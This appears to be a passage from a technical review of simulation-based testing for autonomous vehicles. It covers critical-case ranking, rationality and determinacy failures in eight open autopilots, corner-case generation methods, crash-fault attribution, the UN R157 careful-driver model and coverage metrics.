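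Li and colleagues call their ranking optimal because any other either leaves out hard cases that the vehicle could handle or includes cases that it couldn't. But they can calculate the ranking's upper end only for single conflicts. For a busy intersection with several cars and cyclists, a tester may have to settle for drivable area or for a reference controller, a program that looks for a safe response but may miss one that exists.

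### From one pass to many

A pass with the approaching car at 39 m implies a pass at 50 m only under the assumption that a system that succeeds in a hard case will also succeed in easier ones. Li and colleagues call a system that meets this assumption "rational", after computer scientist Allen Newell's principle that a system will take an action if it knows the action will achieve its goal. The ranking guarantees that the response used at 39 m is also safe at 50 m, but the system still has to choose it.

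Rationality also covers equally hard cases. Sifakis notes that testers often try a simple arrangement of vehicles and assume the same result in a more complicated one that is logically equivalent. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on LMDrive, an autopilot built on a large language model. When one car was approaching from 35 m away, LMDrive merged ahead of it. When they added another car 10 m behind the first, LMDrive waited, although the second car should make no difference to a vehicle merging in front of both. Other autopilots have passed a test and then failed it after testers rotated the whole arrangement on the map.

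The other assumption, determinacy, is that a system restarted from any state it reached during a run would drive the rest of the run in the same way. In the worked example, the ego vehicle starts 20 m from the merge point at 5 m/s. One second later it is 14 m from the merge point at 7 m/s, and the approaching car is 15 m closer. If the system is determinate, a pass from the starting state also counts as a pass from this later state and from every other state along the way. Determinacy is weaker than determinism because the system may still choose among several manoeuvres, as long as it carries out the chosen one consistently.

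Together these properties would save a great deal of testing. A merge test has four parameters: x_e, v_e, x_a and x_f. Once the vehicle has passed a test, rationality would remove the need to test any larger values of x_a and x_f, and determinacy would remove the need to test shorter starting distances that lie along the same manoeuvre.

The tester can then divide the starting speeds into bands. If the ego vehicle starts at 10 m/s instead of 5 m/s, the limits in the example become about 26 m for x_a and 18 m for x_f. Because a slower start needs the approaching car to be further away and a faster start needs more room ahead, combining x_a from the 5 m/s case (39 m) with x_f from the 10 m/s case (18 m) gives the ego vehicle a safe way to go from any starting speed in between. This also assumes that a faster start never makes the vehicle arrive later or more slowly.

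### Tests of eight open autopilots

Li and colleagues checked both assumptions on eight autopilots with published code. Four of them (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) are modular, with separate components for planning and control. The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are end-to-end, meaning that a neural network turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands.

The group had already published detailed results for both sets. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* covers the modular autopilots and reports defects in 3,962 of 14,506 test cases (27.3%). For most manoeuvres, the group varied x_a and x_f between 0 and 320 m, first in 40 m steps, then added cases wherever the vehicle switched between waiting and going. The ego vehicle started at the last point from which it could still stop. For the end-to-end systems, Li and colleagues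 ran each case five times because the Carla simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation.

They tested four manoeuvres: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing an intersection with yield signs, and crossing one with traffic lights just as the light turns yellow. They then sorted the failures into classes:

- Transition failure: the vehicle behaves unsafely around the point where it should switch from waiting to going, often because it overestimates how quickly it can get across.
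- Irrational safety failure: the vehicle passes a case and then fails an easier one.
- Irrational overcaution: the vehicle goes in a harder case but waits in an easier one.
- Overall failure: from a given starting state, the vehicle fails whatever the values of x_a and x_f, either by driving unsafely or by never going.

The percentages below are transition failures as a share of test cases. The other entries are overall failures.

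| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Intersection, yield signs | Intersection, traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | Never went | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5%; never went from 2 of 4 starting states | 47.5% | Never went from 2 of 4 starting states |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Unsafe overall |
| InterFuser | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
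| MILE | 9.5% | Never went | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| Transfuser | 6.8% | Never went | 71.5% | Never went |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | Never went | Unsafe overall | Unsafe overall |

These percentages depend on the grid of cases, many of which the group deliberately placed near the switch from waiting to going, so they are not crash rates. Many of the failures were also not collisions. At the intersection with yield signs, Apollo never hit anything, but it broke a safety rule in 500 of 903 cases, for instance by stopping inside the junction or entering it while the other car was there. In its lane changes, 667 of the 894 defects were software failures and only 15 were collisions.

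Two entries in the later table look wrong when compared with the earlier studies. The counts in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* give Autoware 329 failures in 849 cases at the yield-sign intersection, or 38.8%. The later table's 61.2% matches the share of cases that Autoware passed. The table also lists Transfuser's waiting at the traffic lights as a performance failure, but Transfuser was right to wait. The end-to-end study explains that it had no safe way to cross, because its top speed is 4 m/s and it had to clear 20 m of junction in the 5 seconds before the cross traffic got a green light.

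InterFuser and MILE seem to have done well at the lights. But when Li and colleagues tested both at a red light, both drove through it. Their good results may therefore come from ignoring the lights, which is nearly harmless when the light has only just turned yellow. This is false acceptance near the top of the difficulty scale, because the test cases were hard to time correctly but did not distinguish a system that judged the yellow light well from one that ignored it.

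### Failures on easier cases

Five of the eight autopilots violated rationality. All four end-to-end systems had irrational safety failures in at least one manoeuvre, at rates between 1.7% (InterFuser when merging) and 7.3% (MILE at traffic lights). Apollo was the only modular autopilot with such failures, which occurred in 3.9% of its lane changes. It was also irrationally overcautious in 12.7% of its merges.

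These failures are more troublesome for testers than transition failures, which occur where the theory predicts. Li and colleagues conclude that they undermine critical testing as a method, and find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system. Sifakis considers the result unsurprising because today's AI systems rely heavily on empirical knowledge and lack robust common-sense reasoning.

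The detailed results suggest some less general causes. The end-to-end study identifies five abnormal crashes in InterFuser's merges, each of which happened in only one of five runs. A crash with a 20% chance per run will not appear in any of five runs about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), so some apparent passes in harder cases may have been luck. InterFuser's behavior was even more erratic near the switch from waiting to going. In one merge, the five runs produced four different outcomes: InterFuser waited, merged safely, hit the other car, or was hit by it.

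In all five of those abnormal crashes, the approaching car hit the ego vehicle after it had merged and stopped behind the stationary car. The approaching car was also running InterFuser, because the group gives every moving vehicle in a test the same autopilot. So the fault is still in the software under test, but it lies in how that software follows another car, and the ego vehicle's decision to merge may have been sound.

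This set-up also departs from the derivation, in which the approaching car holds a fixed speed. When the ego vehicle started at 15 m/s, Apollo usually merged when the other car was 65 to 80 m away, waited when it was 90 to 150 m away, and merged again from 160 m. Apollo waited at 90 to 150 m because the other car had time to shift sideways within its lane and pass first. At 65 to 80 m, the other car had no time for this, so it stopped and let the ego vehicle go. The case at 70 m was therefore not simply a harder version of the one at 120 m. A tester could repeat these cases with a scripted approaching car to find out how much of the irrational behaviour comes from the ego vehicle.

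The published rates may also be too low. In one set of merges from a standstill, with the other car 90 m away, Apollo merged safely when the stationary car was 5 to 30 m ahead and collided when it was 90 m or more ahead. By the group's definition, Apollo failed easier cases after passing harder ones, but the table lists these eight collisions as transition failures.

The comparison between the two kinds of autopilot is also uneven. The group adjusted the modular autopilots to make their results repeatable, for instance by fixing a random seed or switching off multithreading. The end-to-end systems still varied between runs and had five chances to fail each case. They also had to interpret simulated camera or lidar data, while the simulator gave the modular systems the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly. A modular system that had to rely on sensors might look less rational than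 these did.

### Starting partway through a manoeuvre

The determinacy results are worse. None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was when braking.

With a constant braking rate b, the distance needed to slow from v to v' is (v² − v'²)/2b, so stopping from 20 m/s takes exactly as far as slowing from 20 to 15 m/s and then stopping from 15 m/s. Apollo's braking distances don't add up this way. It can stop from 20 m/s in 50.0 m, covering the last 20.4 m after it has slowed to 15 m/s, but it needs 31.7 m if it starts braking at 15 m/s. If an obstacle is 25 m ahead when Apollo is travelling at 15 m/s, it can stop in time if it has been braking from 20 m/s, but it will hit the obstacle if it was cruising. The difference grows at higher speeds. At 27.5 m/s, Apollo needs 26.0 m more to stop if it is just starting to brake than if it has been braking from 30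 m/s. For Autoware the difference is 22.1 m.

This happens because the braking rate depends on how long the vehicle has been braking. Apollo increases its deceleration gradually from zero, as a driver braking comfortably would. A car already braking hard and a car cruising at the same speed are arguably in different states, so it is not inconsistent for them to need different distances. Including the current deceleration in the description of the state would remove some of the indeterminacy. The tester would still have to run the extra cases, because a pass from 20 m/s does not cover a car that first detects the obstacle at 15 m/s.

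Li and colleagues found a similar failure when the Carla autopilot crossed an intersection with yield signs. It started 11.05 m from the conflict point at 5.0 m/s, with the approaching car 27.6 m away. It accelerated, crossed safely and stopped behind the car ahead. After its first 2.7 m, it was moving at 6.3 m/s and the approaching car was 20.75 m away. When the group started a new run from that state, the autopilot accelerated less strongly and collided.

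As a remedy, they propose designing the system to calculate each step from the current state alone, by the same rule every time. A constant braking rate trivially meets this requirement.

### Beyond single conflicts in a simulator

All these tests simulate one conflict at a time, with road users who are supposed to obey the rules. The group argues that safe driving on a whole route reduces to safe handling of a few such conflicts, citing a proof by Bozga and Sifakis. The proof rests on assumptions about how the autopilot behaves, so a tester who relies on it has to check those assumptions. The 2024 study leaves roundabouts and some other types of intersection for later work.

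Critical cases find faults that general driving misses. The end-to-end study compares its results with the Carla Leaderboard, a benchmark that scores autopilots over long simulated routes that mix ordinary and dangerous situations. InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no accidents while merging on those routes, but all three crashed when merging in the critical cases.

But the routes also exposed faults that the critical cases could not. InterFuser tended to stop for red lights in the middle of the road instead of at the junction, and often stayed there through several light changes. Transfuser and MILE frequently ignored stop signs. These failures occur in easy situations, which a method aimed at the hardest ones never tests.

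The autopilots tested limit how far the results apply. The end-to-end systems had top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 m/s (14 to 23 km/h), which can hide faults that appear at normal speeds. The LGSVL version dates from 2021. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* responds to the objection that companies build their autopilots with more care by saying that its results agree with real-life observations of autonomous vehicles. This response is weak because the group tested no commercial system, so the table above cannot be used to estimate a robotaxi's failure rate.

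The method itself could carry over more easily. It needs the functions B, TA and VA, which a developer can measure if they are not known explicitly. To measure B, the group started the vehicle towards an obstacle at a given speed and moved the obstacle further away until the vehicle stopped in time.

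## Generating corner cases and checking that a failure counts

Testers can calculate the hardest merge that a vehicle should manage, but they have to search for the situations its designers overlooked. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of how to do this, chosen from 1,673 search results. Machine learning is used in 54 of the studies, optimisation or search in 36, stress-testing techniques such as injecting faults in 28, and formal methods, in which a solver works out scenarios that satisfy logical constraints, in 17. Many studies belong to several groups. The search terms included "dangerous scenario" and "safety violation", so the review's corner cases include many that other authors would call critical.

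Most of these methods can produce crashes quickly. But a crash reveals a weakness only if the vehicle could have avoided it, so testers have to check each failure before they count it.

### Starting from real traffic

Crash records are one source of corner cases. The tester takes a police report, sketch or video of a crash, extracts the road layout and the vehicles' movements, and rebuilds the scene in a simulator with the ego vehicle in place of one of the drivers. Shimanuki and colleagues describe two tools for this, AC3R, which works from police reports, and CRISCE, which works from accident sketches. In *SAFE*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model for the extraction, which lets them combine several kinds of crash data. Their tool generates a scenario within 25 seconds. On 19 crashes of the kind that AC3R can handle, it reproduced one more than AC3R did.

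Rebuilt crashes are plausible because something like them happened. But a police report rarely gives the speed of each car from second to second, so the tool has to fill in much of the motion. The review also found that crash data often come from one country or one type of road. Records of human crashes are only a partial guide to where software will fail.

*LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2024) starts from videos of ordinary traffic in which nobody crashed. Its tool, LEADE, rebuilds each scene and varies it while keeping its meaning the same, to find versions that the driving system handles unsafely. Starting from these videos also helps in checking whether a failure counts, because a person got through the original scene. At least one safe response therefore existed, although a variation could remove it.

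Some testers write corner cases by hand. *3CSim* (Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues, 2024) presents 32 handwritten cases for the Carla simulator, each with nine weather settings and adjustable timing and traffic density. Some are meant to fool the perception software, such as a billboard with a picture of a traffic light, or a pedestrian whose T-shirt shows a stop sign. Others include a clue before the danger appears, such as a football that rolls into the road ahead of the child chasing it. A human driver would recognise that clue, and a program that only varies speeds and distances would never generate it. But handwritten cases cover only what the testers imagined.

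### Evolving a scenario towards a crash

Evolutionary search needs less imagination. The tester describes a scenario as a list of numbers, such as the starting positions and speeds of the other cars, the times at which they change lanes and the amount of rain. A genetic algorithm then works through these steps:

1. It generates a set of random scenarios and runs them in the simulator.
2. It scores each run with a surrogate measure, such as the shortest distance between the ego vehicle and another car.
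3. It keeps the most dangerous scenarios and combines pairs of them, taking some numbers from each.
4. It changes a few numbers at random, runs the new scenarios and repeats the process.

Suppose that in one scenario a car cuts in close to the ego vehicle and then speeds away. In another, a car cuts in far ahead and then brakes. Neither causes a crash, but a scenario that combines the close cut-in with the braking might.

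In a related technique called fuzzing, software testers feed a program altered inputs until it misbehaves. *AV-FUZZER* (2020) combines fuzzing with a genetic algorithm. It found five types of safety violations in Apollo, Baidu's open driving system. *DriveFuzz* (2022) looks for poor driving as well as near misses, using measures derived from the vehicle's physical state. It found 30 new bugs in two driving systems, Autoware and Carla's Behavior Agent, and three more in the simulator.

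A search like this works best when the score changes gradually as the scenario gets worse, as the distance between vehicles does. But if a camera fails only when the sun is below a certain angle, runs just above that angle may look safe, and the score will not steer the search toward a lower sun. Searches guided by distance are therefore better suited to finding timing errors than perception errors. They are also not guaranteed to find the worst case because, as Li and colleagues point out, combining two dangerous scenarios does not always produce a more dangerous one. They may also find the same fault repeatedly, which matters when testers compare the variety of their results.

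The computation required is another limit. Shimanuki and colleagues found that many studies reduce it by simplifying the traffic or altering the behaviour of only one other road user. Those studies would miss a fault that occurs only with three vehicles and a cyclist.

### Training other drivers to cause crashes

Evolutionary search usually fixes the other cars' movements before the run starts. Reinforcement learning can instead train those cars to respond to the ego vehicle as it drives. The 2021 paper *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* described an early version of this approach for motorway traffic.

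The paper treats traffic as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the actions taken in it. Let s_k be the state at step k (the position, speed and heading of each nearby vehicle), and let u_k be the action that a surrounding vehicle takes, such as braking or changing lanes. The probability of a whole scenario X with n steps is then

P(X) = P(s_0) × ∏ P(s_{k+1} | s_k, u_k) × P(u_k | s_k)

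where the product runs over all the steps from k = 0 to n − 1. The overall probability of a crash is the sum over all scenarios:

P(crash) = Σ P(crash | X) × P(X)

The tester changes P(u_k | s_k), which describes how the surrounding drivers behave, because the tester can't change the starting conditions or the laws of motion and shouldn't change the vehicle under test. The researchers first estimated P(u_k | s_k) from about three million data points of real driving at 20 to 40 m/s, then replaced it with a neural network trained to make crashes more likely. The network controlled the surrounding vehicle closest to the ego vehicle and chose among 33 actions. Its reward was +1 for crashing into the ego vehicle, −1 if surrounding vehicles crashed into each other, and 0 otherwise.

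After four days of training, the crash rate had risen from about one in a million to 0.286. That is roughly 290,000 times as high, although the paper says three million. The system under test was a simple pair of formulas for following other cars and changing lanes. When the researchers replaced it with a different driving model, without retraining the aggressive driver, the crash rate was still 10%, so some of what the aggressive driver had learned also worked against a model it had not been trained against.

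The reward doesn't depend on who caused the crash, so the network learned the easiest way to earn it, which was to drive the other car into the ego vehicle. When the researchers grouped about 50,000 of the generated crashes, they found that in most of them the ego vehicle was driving straight ahead when the other car hit it.

They then ran a second version in which the surrounding vehicle could choose only actions that real drivers had taken in the same state:

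π(u | s) = 0 whenever P(u | s) = 0

Here π is the trained behaviour. The two main kinds of crash were now another car cutting in sharply and both cars moving into the same lane at once. According to the paper, some were still inevitable. But others exposed a flaw in the ego vehicle, which had little ability to avoid sideways collisions while changing lanes.

This restriction removes impossible actions but still allows improbable sequences. If real drivers take each of five actions in 1% of the relevant situations, the restriction allows all five in a row, although the product of their probabilities is one in ten billion. A scene that could happen may still not represent real traffic.

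### Language models and generated worlds

Language models can generate scenarios from written rules as well as crash reports. *TARGET* uses one to turn 54 traffic rules into 284 scenarios, and checks the model's output for invented details. Across seven driving systems, these scenarios led to 610 violations, collisions and timeouts. The systems' developers confirmed two of these as genuine problems, so a count of failures can be much higher than a count of confirmed defects. The other 608 weren't necessarily false alarms, since developers may not have examined them all.

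Rules also restrict what the model will produce. A scenario written to test a stop sign probably won't contain a speed-limit sign that the vehicle mistakes for a stop sign. *Drivora* (2026), a shared platform for search-based testing, reports a failure of this kind in a driving system built on a vision-language model, which misread a speed-limit sign and then stood still for a long time.

Generative world models create the sensor data themselves. Most of the older generative methods in the 2025 review only added to image collections, for example by turning a daytime picture into a night-time one. In February 2026, Waymo published an account of the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change a scene by describing what they want, and Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant. They can therefore test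 the perception software on scenes that no fleet has recorded.

Nobody has a recording of the generated scenes to compare them with. If the vehicle fails to brake for a generated elephant, the fault may lie in the vehicle or in how the model generated the lidar points. Realism is harder to establish here than in a conventional simulator, which keeps an exact record of where every object is. A test oracle needs such a record to decide whether the vehicle came too close to an object.

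### Ruling out faults in the test

Some failures come from the test itself. In several older tools, other vehicles can change speed abruptly or appear in places where no car could be. *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian et al., 2024) tried to prevent this by having the other vehicles choose their actions as the test runs. These vehicles obey traffic lights, signal before changing lanes and, by default, keep at least 30 m from the ego vehicle during certain manoeuvres. They can still drive aggressively within those limits, for instance by speeding up to overtake and pull in ahead.

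Limits such as maximum acceleration also need checking. DynNPC sets this maximum at 8 m/s² to match Apollo's settings. A car accelerating at that rate reaches 100 km/h in about 3.5 seconds, which is typical of a sports car. A crash that depends on such acceleration could happen, but not with most cars on the road.

The tester also has to check whether a failure repeats. The DynNPC researchers replay each failure with the recorded movements of the other vehicles, but the run may still differ from the original. Shimanuki and colleagues report that Apollo's results vary between runs of the same scenario, and that this makes failures harder to analyse.

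A failure that doesn't repeat at once may still be real. InterFuser, for example, crashed in one in five runs of the same merging scenario. At that rate, a tester would need 14 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the crash again (1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 0.96). A vehicle that crashes in a fifth of identical situations is dangerous, so a tester who discards every failure that doesn't repeat on the first replay will miss some of the most important ones.

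Once a failure repeats in a simulator, the tester can change one thing, run the scene again and see whether the failure disappears, which is impossible after a real crash. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) automates this comparison to find which part of the driving system caused a violation. On a set of real bugs from open driving systems, the method always identified the right component and the right message between components.

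### Whose fault was the crash?

Researchers reviewing generated crashes have often blamed another road user. The best documented count is in *DiaVio* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran AV-Fuzzer against a newer version of Apollo for 24 hours and collected 192 crashes. Two of them judged each crash separately, and a third helped settle disagreements. They attributed 151 crashes (79%) to other vehicles and 41 to Apollo.

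They also ran DriveFuzz for 24 hours against the Behavior Agent and attributed 10 of the 19 resulting crashes (53%) to other vehicles. Li and colleagues report 10 of 31 (32%), citing a 2024 paper on another tool, TM-fuzzer. The two figures presumably describe separate runs.

In the most extreme case, a simulation experiment ran for 240 hours with other cars that started from random positions and drove at constant speed. It produced 1,109 crashes, all attributed to the other cars, and revealed no defect in the driving system. Li and colleagues credit this result to *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

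| Source of the scenarios | Crashes | Not attributed to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions, constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer, rerun for *DiaVio* | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz, rerun for *DiaVio* | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| DriveFuzz, from the TM-fuzzer paper | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| Carla Leaderboard, random starting states | 104 | 25 (24%) |
| Other cars trained by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 per method | 5.9% to 36.7% |

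The last two rows also come from Li and colleagues, the final one from a 2025 paper on the AuthSim tool. The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the studies used different driving systems, simulators and judges.

The DynNPC study allows a fairer comparison, since it ran five tools against the same version of Apollo for 12 hours each and repeated the experiment five times. It counted other violations as well as crashes, such as running a red light or failing to reach the destination. These are the averages on a straight road:

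| Tool | Violations reported | Attributed to Apollo | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 245.8 | 36.6 | 15% |
| AutoFuzz | 160.6 | 27.6 | 17% |
| CRISCO | 138.4 | 67.4 | 49% |
| BehAVExplor | 101.8 | 75.8 | 74% |
| DynNPC | 190.2 | 153.4 | 81% |

AV-Fuzzer reported the most violations, but BehAVExplor found twice as many that were Apollo's fault as AV-Fuzzer did. Choosing a tool by its total number of violations would therefore have been a mistake. The group that ran this comparison also built DynNPC and used its own diagnosis tool to help determine fault, so an independent repeat would be useful.

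That diagnosis tool, DiaVio, is a language model trained on real accident reports. It took two hours to assign fault in the 211 crashes from AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz, whereas the researchers had needed three days. Its results matched theirs for 198 crashes. In the other 13, it assigned fault to the ego vehicle when the researchers had assigned it to another party. This kind of mistake is better than the reverse, because it takes up some of an engineer's time but doesn't hide a defect. Still, only 50 of the crashes were the ego vehicle's fault, which is a small sample for showing that the tool never misses a real failure.

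Few researchers seem to regard all this as a major limitation. Only nine of the 110 studies in the 2025 review discuss limitations involving the behaviour of other road users or the handling of collisions, including crashes in which the ego vehicle had no opportunity to react.

Some tools are designed so that testers need not decide which vehicle caused a violation. *scenoRITA* (Huai et al., 2023) requires other road users to obey traffic law and leave the ego vehicle ample time to react. The Doppelgänger study runs the same driving software in every vehicle, so any violation is a fault in that software. This revealed 123 violations in Apollo, which the researchers traced to eight categories of bug. *Drivora* offers the same kind of test, which has exposed a deadlock where several copies of one system block each other. However, testing a vehicle only against copies of itself leaves out situations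 such as a human driver running a red light.

### Should a safe vehicle cope with drivers who break the rules?

Li and colleagues think these tests should not include drivers who break the law, and their nominal conditions already exclude them. They call it a false rejection when a failure is counted against a system that could not have handled the situation, and they cite the attribution counts as evidence that this happens often. They also argue that to write a rule-breaking driver who is dangerous but still leaves the ego vehicle a way out, the tester has to predict what the ego vehicle can do at every moment.

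An autonomous vehicle on public roads will meet drivers who break the rules. Shimanuki and colleagues note that many of the incidents reported for Waymo's vehicles involved human drivers who rear-ended them or ran red lights. In *3CSim*, Čávojský and colleagues include handwritten cases of a car coming the wrong way down a one-way street and an ambulance speeding through traffic lights, and they expect the autonomous vehicle to get through both safely.

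The DynNPC researchers take a position in between. They say that a driving system should behave safely when others break the rules, but that nobody should expect it to survive impossible behaviour, such as a car that jumps to a new speed or runs a red light too late for anyone to stop. (In their own tests, the other vehicles obey the lights.)

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides want to support different claims. Someone who ranks merges by difficulty needs a limit on what other drivers may do, because otherwise a harder case is always possible. Traffic law provides that limit. But a developer who claims that a vehicle is safe on public roads can't leave out drivers who break the law, because they are a common cause of crashes. A vehicle could pass every test that Li and colleagues propose and still hit a car that had been visibly running a red light for three seconds.

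Whether a crash is a false rejection depends on whether the vehicle could have avoided it, but the attribution counts only measure blame. A driver who pulls out without looking is to blame for the collision, yet an attentive driver on the main road might have had plenty of time to brake. Some of the 151 AV-Fuzzer crashes attributed to other vehicles may be like this, and those would reveal real weaknesses in Apollo. If a vehicle at fault always had a safer option, anywhere from 0 to 151 of the 192 crashes could be false rejections.

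### The careful driver as a standard

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable, its guidance describes how a competent and careful human driver would react. If this driver would have avoided the crash, the system should have too, even if another driver was to blame for breaking the rules. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, uses the same idea of foreseeable and preventable collisions.

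The regulation models the driver with a short calculation. The model driver notices a car cutting in from the next lane once that car has moved 0.375 m sideways from the centre of its lane, then needs 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and a car cuts in at a steady 10 m/s. The gap between them shrinks as follows:

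- During the first 1.15 seconds, before any braking, it shrinks by 10 × 1.15 = 11.5 m.
- While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 5.5 m, and the difference in speed falls to 7.7 m/s.
- At full braking, it shrinks by a last 7.7²/(2 × 7.6) ≈ 3.9 m before the speeds are equal.

The careful driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m. A machine that reacted instantly with the same brakes at full force would need only 10²/(2 × 7.6) ≈ 6.6 m. This gives three ranges:

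| Gap when the lane change becomes noticeable | Instant full braking | Careful driver | What a crash shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 6.6 m | Too late | Too late | Braking could not have prevented it |
| 6.6 to 21 m | Avoids it | Too late | The system reacted more slowly than a machine might, but the standard excuses it |
| More than 21 m | Avoids it | Avoids it | The system failed |

In the middle range, the answer to "Was a safe response possible?" depends on the standard the tester uses. A crash at 15 m counts as a failure if the tester considers only what the vehicle can physically do, but not if the tester compares the vehicle with a careful human driver. Developers who promise to do better than human drivers should want to know about these crashes even if a regulator would excuse them.

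A fixed distance is a poor filter because the gap a careful driver needs depends on how much slower the other car is. The same calculation gives about 9 m for a difference of 5 m/s and more than 36 m for 15 m/s. A rule that other cars may cut in only when they are at least 30 m ahead, like the default in DynNPC, would exclude many fair tests in the first case and allow unfair ones in the second. DynNPC reports the second problem in its own results, where some lane changes satisfied the rule but left Apollo too little time to avoid a collision.

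This version of the careful driver model only brakes, although a real driver might steer into an empty lane. It also reacts only once the other car moves, whereas a good driver may see a queue in the next lane and expect somebody to pull out of it. An experienced driver might therefore have slowed down earlier and avoided a crash that the model classes as unpreventable.

The model is also least useful for corner cases that depend on perception. It assumes that the driver sees the other car as soon as that car has moved 0.375 m. For a motorcycle with a low sun behind it, the tester needs to know when a careful driver would first have seen it, which can't be worked out from reaction times. An experiment with human drivers in the same light might show this, but the tester would have to repeat it for each kind of glare, haze or spray.

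## Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of a defined space of situations that the tests have reached. A search can run thousands of scenarios and find dozens of fair failures but still leave most of the operational design domain untried. The definition of the space can affect measured coverage more than the testing does.

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) measured the coverage of the same set of simulated drives in several ways. They ran 100 five-minute simulations in Carla with random maps, weather and times of day, and treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. They cut the recordings into 113,767 segments, such as one passage through a junction, and used logical rules to check each segment for features such as a stop sign or oncoming traffic. Each possible combination of features is a scenario class, and coverage is the share of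 classes that occurred at least once.

| Features counted | Share of classes that occurred |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, daylight and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all conditions | Over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

Every row covers the same driving. With all features counted, 3,702 classes never occurred. Some of these may be impossible, because the method rules out only some contradictions. Others are just rare. For example, overtaking occurred in 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads, and never together with a red light. A list of 3,702 missing classes is too long to be useful, so Schallau and colleagues also list the pairs of features that never occurred together, such as a stop sign in heavy traffic, which testers can target with new scenarios.

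### Bins and their combinations

Speeds and distances are continuous, so testers divide them into bins before counting. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a language model to write simulation code and then measured how well the resulting scenarios covered five parameters:

- speed of the ego vehicle: 7 bins
- speed of the pedestrian or cyclist: 5 bins
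- angle of approach: 8 bins
- initial distance: 9 bins
- time of appearance: 6 bins

Their coverage index is the average share of bins that the tests reached, here with equal weights:

(7/7 + 5/5 + 8/8 + 9/9 + 6/6) / 5 = 1.0

They describe this as 100% coverage of the parameter space. Nine well-chosen runs would have been enough to reach that figure, since no parameter has more than nine bins. The bins can combine in 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 ways, so the 1,024 runs can reach at most about 6.8% of the combinations. A fairer limit is probably 3.4%, because two of the five parameters describe a pedestrian or cyclist, and only 512 runs belonged to the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios.

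The paper also reports that the tests included 87% of the "critical" combinations, meaning high-risk sets of values such as a high speed with a low time to collision. It doesn't give the number of critical combinations. If each one fixes all five parameters, there were at most 1,177, because 1,024 runs can't cover 87% of a larger number. The 87% therefore applies to a small, selected part of the 15,120 combinations, and a reader would need the list of critical ones to judge it.

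The index also ignores weather and lighting, although the researchers varied both. In low light and rain, the ego vehicle's sensors sometimes detected other road users late. If the researchers had run every scenario in dry daylight, they would have missed this problem, and the index would still have been 1.0.

Coverage also depends on the width of the bins. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that finer bins require more tests, while coarser ones leave more of the parameter space untested. Zhao and colleagues call the choice of width arbitrary. In the earlier merge example, the ego vehicle could go only if the approaching car was at least 39 m away. A bin from 35 to 45 m would include both merges the vehicle must refuse and merges it can make, yet a single run at 42 m would count as covering it. Counting the states that a run passes through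 would also require assuming determinacy, which the open autopilots tested by Li and colleagues mostly lacked.

### Testing pairs and triples

T-way combinatorial testing is a compromise between filling every bin and running every combination. The tester chooses a number t and ensures that every combination of values for any t parameters occurs in at least one run. With t = 2, for example, every ego speed has to occur with every distance and with every angle, but not with every pairing of distance and angle. A set of runs that achieves this is called a covering array.

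Applied to the five parameters above, the method gives these numbers:

| t | Combinations to cover | Fewest runs that could cover them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 9 |
| 2 | 485 | At least 72 |
| 3 | 3,325 | At least 504 |
| 4 | 11,274 | At least 3,024 |
| 5 | 15,120 | 15,120 |

The lower limits come from the parameters with the most bins. Distance and angle alone have 9 × 8 = 72 pairs, and each run can include only one of them, so covering them all takes at least 72 runs. The smallest array may be larger than the limit. Finding the smallest array is NP-hard, as Zhang and colleagues note, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Even so, 1,024 well-chosen runs could easily have covered all the pairs.

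*ComOpT* (2021) applies the method to categories such as weather, manoeuvre and type of junction. It leaves out impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a straight road, and chooses each new scenario to cover as many untested combinations as possible. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), ComOpT found many failures in Apollo.

The argument for small values of t is based on experience with other software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of software failures. That figure may not hold for a neural network that processes camera images. The same paper warns that a fault may need more than t conditions at once, so testers usually add other methods, such as random testing.

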